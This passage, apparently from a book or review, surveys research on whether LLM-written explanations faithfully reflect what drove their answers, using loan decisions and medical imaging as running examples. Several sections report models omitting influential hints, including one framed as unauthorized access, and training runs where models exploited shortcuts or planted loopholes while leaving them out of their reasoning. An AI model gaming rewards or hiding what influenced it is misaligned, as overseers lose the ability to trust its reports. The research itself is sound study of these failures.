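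Survey opinions have no right answer, so an experiment that asks for them can't show whether explaining improves accuracy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 LLMs 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The added sentence raised accuracy from 49 to 56 percent.

How much a model's accuracy gains from reasoning before it answers depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared five small LLMs with and without written reasoning. On logic problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65 to 90 percent. On spotting anachronisms in statements about history, it made no difference to that model's accuracy, and it lowered that of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 78 to 67 percent. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence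 in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), LLMs had to support each label with evidence from a document. GPT-4 was usually slightly more accurate when it gave the label before the evidence, while Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference between the two orders.

Training a model to write its explanation before its answer can make the answer worse. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) trained LLMs on patient records with explanations from a writer who already knew the diagnosis. Models that learned to write the explanation first predicted less well, and their performance recovered when they were trained on the same text with the diagnosis first. A real patient's diagnosis is unknown when the model starts writing, so the model has to imitate an explanation written in hindsight and then base its prediction on the result.

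Asking for an explanation may affect reasoning models less, since they generate a reasoning trace either way. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked LLMs to choose between risky options and give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. The choices of conversational models shifted with the format, while more than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1, gave stable answers. The style of the explanation seems to matter little when the answer comes first. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of 58 cases in each of two datasets. Its predictions matched across all three styles in 56 cases from one dataset and 55 from the other.

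A lender can add SHAP to a classifier after testing it, and the test results still hold because SHAP doesn't change the classifier's outputs. Asking an LLM for an explanation, however, can change its verdict. If the lender tests an LLM on verdicts alone and then has it write explanations for loan officers, the officers are using a system the lender hasn't tested.

### Why explanations come unasked

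Language models often include an explanation even when the prompt does not ask for one. Of the answers to Akimitsu's prompts that did not ask, 58 percent contained an explanation.

Language models probably explain their answers because of how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to write more like the preferred responses. People tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers, and giving reasons is an easy way to add detail. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise trace the plausibility of LLM explanations partly to training for coherent and helpful responses, which can also make wrong answers more convincing. Preference training is probably not the only cause, since the text LLMs first learn from includes many worked solutions.

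This habit makes the effect of explaining harder to measure. Akimitsu's request for an explanation raised the share of answers that had one from 58 to 93 percent, so more than half had one even without the request. If the request improved accuracy only by adding missing explanations, its gain of about six points came from roughly a third of the answers, and explaining raised accuracy on those by about 18 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the request may also have made other explanations more thorough.

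### What the user gets to see

A reasoning model can combine both orders. It generates a trace *r*, then a verdict, then a short explanation for the user:

P(*r*, *y*, *e* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*) · P(*e* | *x*, *r*, *y*)

The trace can change the verdict, but the explanation can't because the model writes it afterward. Which of the two a loan officer reads depends on the product. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek R1 can read the raw trace. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it instead showed users a model-written summary of the trace. A summary is easier to read, but the trace is the text that influenced the verdict, and the reader can't check what the summary left out.

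Other products show only the explanation that follows the answer. That explanation may come from a different LLM from the one that answered. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek V3 wrote justifications for R1's answers.

The order in which a model writes its reasons and its decision is a poor guide to how it reached the decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a loan prompt for cases that an LLM has already decided wrongly. The prompt asks for an analysis of the earlier failure, then a message to the applicant, then a decision of "Approved" or "Denied". It also tells the model that its previous decision was wrong. Because there are only two options, this reveals the new decision before the model writes the message, even though the message comes first in the answer. The applicant would not learn any of this from the message, because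 the prompt forbids any hint of a second evaluation.

### Answers that exist before the reasons

An LLM can also settle on an answer before it writes any reasons, without such a hint. Cox and colleagues tested for this using activations, the internal values that a model calculates as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the model's eventual yes-or-no answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms for all five models, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic problems. Written reasoning had also generally improved accuracy most on logic problems, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

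A probe might pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To check, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and the written reasons changed to support the new one. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible now called him a basketball player and accepted the sentence. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Steering the activations reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning trace often contained reasons for the new decision.

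A model can keep writing its reasoning trace after it has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared what a probe could read from the activations of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with what another LLM could tell from the trace alone. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the trace revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's answer became identifiable from the activations and the trace at almost the same time, and the gap for GPT-OSS was smaller than on MMLU-Redux. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often settle on their answer in a single step and then write further steps that leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of performance.

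None of these studies tested loan decisions, but if a loan decision is more like a recall question than a logic puzzle, the LLM's decision to decline the applicant may be nearly fixed before it writes about the debts, even when the reasons come before the answer.

### Sarkar's argument and the reply from written reasoning

Sarkar argues that the same process writes the answer and the explanation, so explanations are "outputs like any other". Sarkar rejects even the term "post-hoc rationalisation", because it suggests that the model has looked back at its own reasoning. In one of Sarkar's examples, New York lawyers filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, it replied that it was and that the case could be found on legal databases. The lawyer treated this reply as a check on the earlier output, but it came from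 the same source and was just as unreliable.

Experiments that replace a model's written reasons support the view that reasons given before an answer are part of the computation that produces it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of models that choose physical movements, leaving the images, instructions and model unchanged. The decisions followed the substituted reasoning, even when it was plausible but wrong. Cox and colleagues found that substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, although the probe could predict the original answers before the reasoning began. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The models often didn't need the written reasons to reach their answers, but wrong reasons could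 still change those answers.

So the reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. If the LLM writes that the applicant's debts leave little room for a setback, that sentence may well make "decline" a more likely answer. But a reader can't tell from the sentence why the model wrote about debts and not about income, a choice that came from P(*e* | *x*).

Another response is that people's accounts of their own decisions are also selective and sometimes made up afterward. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) lists this among rival views. The similarity is a good reason not to hold LLMs to a standard that humans fail, but it doesn't make the loan paragraph more accurate.

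### Can a model report its own internal states?

Sarkar's premise that the model cannot access the process behind its answer is too simple for the LLMs in common use. Their networks contain attention heads, components that draw on activations from earlier positions in the text. The activations that led to "decline" are therefore still available while the model writes its paragraph. But *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the model will use them, because it could build a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading the explanation can't show whether it did. Even an explanation that never mentions debts may come from a computation that used them.

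In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether language models have access to their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have invented other details in their reports.

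Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles asking a model to explain an answer it has already given. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant to say the word. The text was identical in both cases, so the model's account must have depended on its earlier activations.

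Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injected concept amounts to introspection, because the model may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, without any tampering with the model's internals. Four open models often reported this as an injection, even after instructions that explained the difference.

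In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a task that is harder to pass by detecting only that something is unusual. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three open models averaged between 44 and 66 percent correct, where guessing among the positions would give 10 percent. The researchers also found a few attention heads that help select the position. When they redirected those heads to another position, the models usually reported that one instead. This is direct evidence that a later step can read and report an earlier internal state. However, the test favored the models because it used only the concepts that each one located best. In one version of the task, LLaMA 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of runs without an injection.

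*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether a model can report how much weight it gave to each feature, which a loan officer would want to know. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each choosing between options of one kind, such as condos, loans or vacations. Each person's choices followed five randomly generated weights that never appeared in the training data. The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models to report those weights in separate sessions. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was close to zero for models that hadn't been trained on the choices, so common sense does not explain the result. It rose to about 0.75 after the trained models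 practised reporting weights for other imaginary people.

Singh and colleagues note that these reports may still come from knowledge the models stored during training, rather than from monitoring a particular decision. Training does seem to help with other kinds of self-report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations explained them better than other models trained for the same task, including more capable ones.

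Two results from late 2026 support Sarkar. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six LLMs guess which answer came from a teenager, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, but without hints it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. The paper concludes that such explanations are plausible text rather than a readout of the model's judgment, although the model most subject to a bias is also right to name it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed how models behaved and that a probe could still detect where the answer formed. Apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, the models reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, even though the information was there and they could learn to name the state without error.

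## Whether the written explanation reports what moved the prediction

Researchers can check an explanation without reading the model's activations by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If an LLM declines a loan and cites the applicant's debts, the same application with much lower debts should have a better chance of approval. LIME and SHAP also change inputs, but here the changes test an explanation that the LLM has already written.

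### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model each question with and without an added cue that doesn't affect which answer is correct. They keep the questions where the cue changed the model's answer. They then know that the cue influenced the model, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice examples whose correct option was always (A). The model then judged whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence, with "implausible" as option (A). Without the pattern, the model wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered "plausible". With the pattern, it wrote that the phrase probably belongs to American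 football or golf, and answered "implausible". A reader could not tell from this explanation that the pattern had changed the answer. Cues like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

Those models had no special training to reason before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. One hint offered the answer as information from unauthorized access to a computer system, which an overseer would want to know about. Claude mentioned that hint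 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Such cues rarely change newer models' answers, which makes the test less informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and quotes Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that the company lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". If a hint changes 300 of an older model's answers to 1,000 questions but only 5 of a newer model's, those 5 explanations are too few to estimate how often the newer model reports what influenced its answers. Its resistance to hints is welcome but doesn't make its explanations more faithful. An applicant's postcode, for example, could still influence its decisions without appearing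 in its explanations.

### Removing what the explanation cites

Researchers can also test features that were in the original input. If the LLM scores the importance of every feature along with its answer, they can check those scores with the deletion test used for LIME explanations.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs' own scores for how much each word mattered with post-hoc methods. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B match database records from ten datasets. For example, one record might list a Nikon D850 with a full-frame CMOS sensor and the other a Nikon D750 with a CMOS sensor. The LLM answers that they don't match and gives a score of 0.8 to "D850", 0.6 to "D750" and 0.1 to "Full-frame". Removing the two model numbers leaves descriptions of two Nikon cameras with similar sensors, so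 an LLM that relied on those numbers should then have trouble telling the cameras apart.

The researchers deleted between 10 and 90 percent of the features, starting with the most important. They plotted the LLM's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, against the share deleted. They measured faithfulness by the area under this curve. A smaller area is better because it means performance fell sharply early on. The table shows the range of averages across the three LLMs and, for the LLMs' own scores, across three prompts.

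| Source of the importance scores | Scores for whole fields | Scores for single words |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM's own explanation | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Lemon, a method based on LIME | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| CERTA | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

CERTA copies values from other records into one record of the pair until the LLM's answer flips, then counts how often each field was involved. Both post-hoc methods were significantly more faithful than the LLMs' own scores. All the methods did worse on an artificial dataset with 105 fields per record, but the post-hoc methods still did better than the LLMs' own scores.

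The LLMs' own scores were also unstable. When Teofili and colleagues changed the style of the prompt, Claude's rankings for the same pair of records had an average correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37, where 1 means an identical order. Scores for whole fields had almost no correlation with scores for the words inside them. With two of the three prompts, Claude's scores were also far less faithful (by about 0.47 on the same scale) when its prediction was wrong, which is when a loan officer most needs a faithful explanation. A prompt with ten worked examples cut that gap to 0.09, and the post-hoc methods showed almost no gap with any model.

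The LLM's own scores have the advantage of needing no extra queries. The researchers therefore built a hybrid called Ellmer, which collects the features that the LLM ranks highest under several prompts and runs the post-hoc method mainly on those. It came close to the post-hoc methods in quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. An LLM's own account can therefore help narrow down which features to test, even when it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

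### Why an earlier comparison ended in a draw

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) found that neither ChatGPT's own scores nor post-hoc methods were clearly better. ChatGPT labeled 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and scored the importance of every word. The researchers then removed the words each method scored highest and measured how far ChatGPT's confidence fell. When ChatGPT gave its answer before its scores, the average drop was 0.27 for its own top words, 0.27 for LIME's, and 0.20 for those found by occlusion, which removes one word at a time. Other measures gave similarly close results.

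One result suggests that the measurements were too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones. The researchers checked whether each method's ranking of words matched the effect of deleting them. Occlusion should do very well on this check because it ranks words by exactly that effect, but it scored about zero, as did LIME and ChatGPT. ChatGPT tended to state its confidence in round numbers, and deleting a single word seldom changed the number it gave, so words often tied and the program broke the ties at random.

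LIME was also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues used an average of 183 altered copies of each input, rather than the software's default of 5,000, to save money and time. Each explanation still took about 20 minutes. Although the methods had similar scores, they disagreed widely about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests may have been too weak, or that all the explanations were mediocre.

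The database study is better evidence because it covered more models and datasets and its test found clear differences between the methods. The tasks may also explain some of the difference. A product match can depend on one model number, but the opinion in a film review is often spread over many words, so removing a few of them may have little effect on the prediction.

Both studies tested lists of scores rather than prose. Such lists are easy to check by deletion but unlike what most users read. To check a paragraph about a loan with the phrase "leave little room for a setback" to describe existing debts, a researcher has to decide which features it refers to and how much weight it implies for each.

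### Whether deletion is a fair test of a language model

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for LLMs, partly because an answer that changes after a deletion may have changed by chance. Researchers can largely control this randomness. Teofili and colleagues used the setting that minimizes it and ran every experiment five times, and their results varied by less than 5 percent between runs.

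Sensitivity to wording is harder to control. Removing a comma can change an LLM's answer, so deleting a word may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Some deletions leave text so odd that the LLM refuses to respond, so Huang and colleagues had to tell ChatGPT to do its best whether or not a sentence made sense.

An LLM can also use what it learned in training to make up for deleted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that LLMs may still assign a sentiment to a text after all the words that express one are gone. In the loan example, the D3 grade and the 17 percent interest rate carry much of the same information. If a researcher deletes the grade, the LLM may infer poor credit from the rate and still decline the loan. The test would then count the grade as unimportant, even though the LLM relied on it when it was present.

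These objections apply to Lemon and CERTA as much as to the LLM's own scores, so they do not by themselves explain why the post-hoc methods did better. The post-hoc methods may have an advantage because they find important features by altering records, which is also how the test checks them. A method could do well by describing how an LLM responds to damaged records, which may differ from how it handles intact ones.

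The advantage is even clearer in another test from the database study, where the goal was an edit that would reverse the LLM's answer. The LLMs' edits worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on average. CERTA's always worked, but that was nearly guaranteed because CERTA alters a record until the answer flips.

Herrewijnen and colleagues still regard faithfulness as necessary, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They want tests of faithfulness that account for randomness and wording, and they would also judge explanations by whether people can act on them.

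### Predicting the model's other answers

Researchers can test both prose explanations and scores, without using deletion, by checking whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Suppose an LLM declines the applicant with the D3 grade and writes that 60 months is too long for someone with these debts. A reader would expect the same applicant to have a better chance with a 36-month term. If the LLM is just as likely to decline that application, the explanation has misled the reader.

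Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned entries from seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For six of the datasets, they paired each question with another real entry that differed in at most two features, so the models never saw damaged text.

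A second LLM, the predictor, saw the first question and the model's answer, then guessed how the model would answer the second question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The predictor has to guess the model's answer even if that answer is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which uses a similar setup, reminds the predictor in its instructions that the model is sometimes wrong.

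If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is its accuracy with it, the score is

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 78 percent, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, so they removed about 27 percent of the errors the predictor would otherwise have made. A negative gain means the explanations lowered the predictor's accuracy.

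Explanations from every model raised prediction accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gives gains of 11 to 37 percent. The result held when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. The average gain was 43 percent on questions about diabetes but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas.

One of those dilemmas shows how an explanation can fail. A car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and wrote that because the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, contrary to the principle it had given. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

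Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of such explanations ranged from about 6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. On questions about people's income, explanations misled the predictors more often when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did, so the failures did not look like attempts to hide social bias.

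### How much of that is self-knowledge

A good explanation of a heart disease diagnosis might help a predictor even if the model that made the diagnosis did not write it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the leading models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
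|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Every model family's own explanations were better, and the differences were statistically clear. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have knowledge about themselves that outsiders lack. Part of the advantage may come from access to the reasoning trace, but the Gemma models had no trace and still showed a small advantage.

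The table also supports a less optimistic reading. Another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 percent of the gain, although that model had no access to the original computation. Most of the gain therefore came from information that any capable model would write in support of the answer. This information was useful because these models make similar decisions for similar reasons, and only a small part of the gain depended on self-knowledge.

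The gain also measures something slightly different from whether an explanation names the actual causes of a prediction. An LLM might rely on the credit grade but write about the interest rate. Since the two usually move together, the explanation would help a reader predict most decisions while naming the wrong cause. It would mislead the reader about an applicant with a poor grade and an unusually low rate.

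LLMs made all these predictions, so the test does not show how much a human reader would learn. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and LLMs as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. On balance, the evidence suggests that LLM explanations carry some information, but it doesn't justify trusting any single one.

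### Training models to mention what influenced them

Developers might be able to train models to give more faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The added word changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

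During training, the model earns a reward if its explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer or leaves out one that did not. This closes a loophole in the hint test, which a model could pass by mentioning every cue regardless of its effect. Suppose that researchers make 100 insertions with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
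| The word changed the answer | 18 | 12 |
| The word did not change the answer | 14 | 56 |

The hint test uses only the top row and gives the model 18 out of 30, or 60 percent. Cheah and colleagues instead use the correlation between influence and mention:

(18 × 56 − 14 × 12) / √(30 × 70 × 32 × 68) ≈ 0.39

A model that mentioned every word would score 100 percent on the hint test but get no credit here.

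Before training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored close to zero. Training raised their scores to as high as 0.66 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.69 on a dataset that was not used in training. The researchers also ruled out cheating, such as copying large parts of the question into the explanation.

The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion would change their decision. The models learned to do this well, with a correlation above 0.66, but still struggled to mention the influential words when they explained their decisions. An LLM can therefore learn what influences its decisions and still leave that out of its explanations.

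The models were trained to report only the influence of random words and of phrases expressing the user's opinion, and learning to report one kind hardly helped with the other. Llama showed some transfer from random words to opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed none. A lender could not assume that a model trained this way would report the influence of income or a postcode.

### A penalty that taught a model to leave things out

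Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Models sometimes earn a high score during training by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, and developers try to discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, found that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the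 end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned ones would have concluded that the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the percentages do not describe how Gemini 4 behaves.

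Models can also leave shortcuts out of their written reasoning when nobody penalizes that reasoning. In another experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, models trained with a planted loophole learned to exploit it more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Training may put similar pressure on the explanations that users read. If raters mark down explanations that mention an irrelevant influence, a model could learn to stop mentioning it while still being influenced. Cheah and colleagues and Google both found that faithfulness can change with training, so a test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

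### Whether readers notice

A loan officer usually sees one application and one explanation, without the altered versions that researchers use to detect unfaithful explanations. GPT-5.2's reason for not swerving looks sensible to a reader who hasn't seen the version with the groups reversed.

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) studied how people react to explanations that LLMs write. Participants judged headlines that an LLM had written for news articles, with and without explanations. When participants could compare several responses, explanations increased their trust, and whether the explanation was faithful affected that trust. When they saw each response separately, explanations no longer increased trust, and participants trusted deceptive responses as much as the others.

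People normally see AI advice one response at a time, so the second result is closer to everyday use. But the study measured trust in headlines, which have no single right answer. It doesn't show how often an unfaithful explanation would lead a loan officer to a wrong decision.

### The explanation that EU law requires

A convincing but unfaithful explanation can also be a legal problem. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer whom a mobile phone company rejected after an automated credit check, that this information must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role of high-risk AI systems,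 such as those for credit scoring, in certain decisions. That right was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such systems until as late as December 2027. A lender that only forwarded an LLM's explanation would struggle to show that the explanation described the procedure actually applied. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A lender can find this out by running the LLM again on altered applications.

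## Written explanations tested against heatmaps on the same task

The cleanest way to test whether written or post-hoc explanations lead to better decisions is to show everyone the same prediction, with text for some people and a heatmap for others. Tests of faithfulness can't answer this question. Few experiments come close to this design, and most of them used medical images. In those experiments, text and heatmaps led to similar average accuracy, but people who had only text were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

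### Chest X-rays with text, a heatmap or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students look for disease in chest X-rays with an AI's help. All had some training in reading X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each person saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. In every condition, 70 percent of the suggestions were correct. The same classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants they were working with four different AIs so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next.

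A small language model attached to the classifier wrote the explanations, using the image and the label the classifier had already chosen. The researchers had trained this model on passages from hospital radiology reports that link a finding to the evidence for it, so it also learned how radiologists express certainty and doubt. A current LLM would write more fluently, so the effects may be larger or smaller with the systems people use now.

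Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with the saliency map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3 percent of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8 percent for the other types of explanation.

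This wasn't visible in the average because the AI was usually right. A loss of 6.2 points on 30 percent of the X-rays lowers total accuracy by 1.9 points, and a gain of 2.7 points on the other 70 percent cancels that loss. When people saw both the text and the map, they caught more of the AI's errors than with text alone. The map seems to have helped them doubt the text.

### Good explanations of wrong advice

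Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to score how correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. This score doesn't measure faithfulness, because the radiologists judged whether the explanation was true of the X-ray, not whether it described the classifier. An explanation of a wrong suggestion can therefore score well. For example, if the suggestion is bleeding in the lung and the patient isn't bleeding, the text can still be mostly true because it correctly describes a hazy patch that would fit bleeding.

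The researchers split the explanations into a lower-scoring half and a higher-scoring half, which gives four cases. They illustrated each with an X-ray:

| | Lower-scoring explanation | Higher-scoring explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | "Revealing": the AI suggests atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The explanation is poor, and this helps people notice the error. | "Misleading": the AI suggests alveolar haemorrhage, or bleeding into the air sacs. The explanation is good, and people accept the error. |
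| **AI right** | "Confusing": the AI suggests aspiration, meaning inhaled food or fluid. The explanation is poor, and people do worse than with the suggestion alone. | "Convincing": the AI suggests pneumonia. The explanation is good, and most people accept it. |

In the revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation is a good clue to whether the AI is right, and combining text with a saliency map worked best. Kayser and colleagues estimated accuracy at 76.5 percent with text alone. Accuracy with the combination was 7.1 points higher than that, and 6.3 points higher than with the AI's suggestion and no explanation. In the misleading and confusing cases, the quality of the explanation suggests the wrong conclusion about whether the AI is right, and accuracy with saliency maps fell by 4.9 points.

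The quality of the explanation made less difference when people saw only text. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did 6.6 points better with text than with a map, because they were more willing to accept poor text. When the AI was wrong but the text was good, they agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than people who saw no explanation. A bad heatmap may be easier to recognize, for example if it highlights an area outside the lungs, while bad text still reads like a radiology report. The participants' ratings fit this account. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated saliency maps as more useful the worse the maps were, but their ratings of text showed no such pattern.

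Participants nevertheless ranked the AI with text as their favorite on average and the AI with saliency maps last, behind the one with no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although both were the same classifier. They did not skim the text, spending an average of 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with text, compared with 39.6 seconds with a map and 36.0 seconds with neither.

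The study made many comparisons, which raises the chance that some differences were flukes. After a statistical correction for this, some differences were no longer significant, but the combination still helped in the revealing and convincing cases.

### Skin photographs with an LLM

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a similar comparison with text from GPT-4V, a general-purpose LLM that can read images. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the AI's help, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

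Everyone with AI help saw a prediction from the same classifier and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs from the training data, or GPT-4V's text. GPT-4V did not make the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain that answer, so its text was an after-the-answer justification. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

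| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

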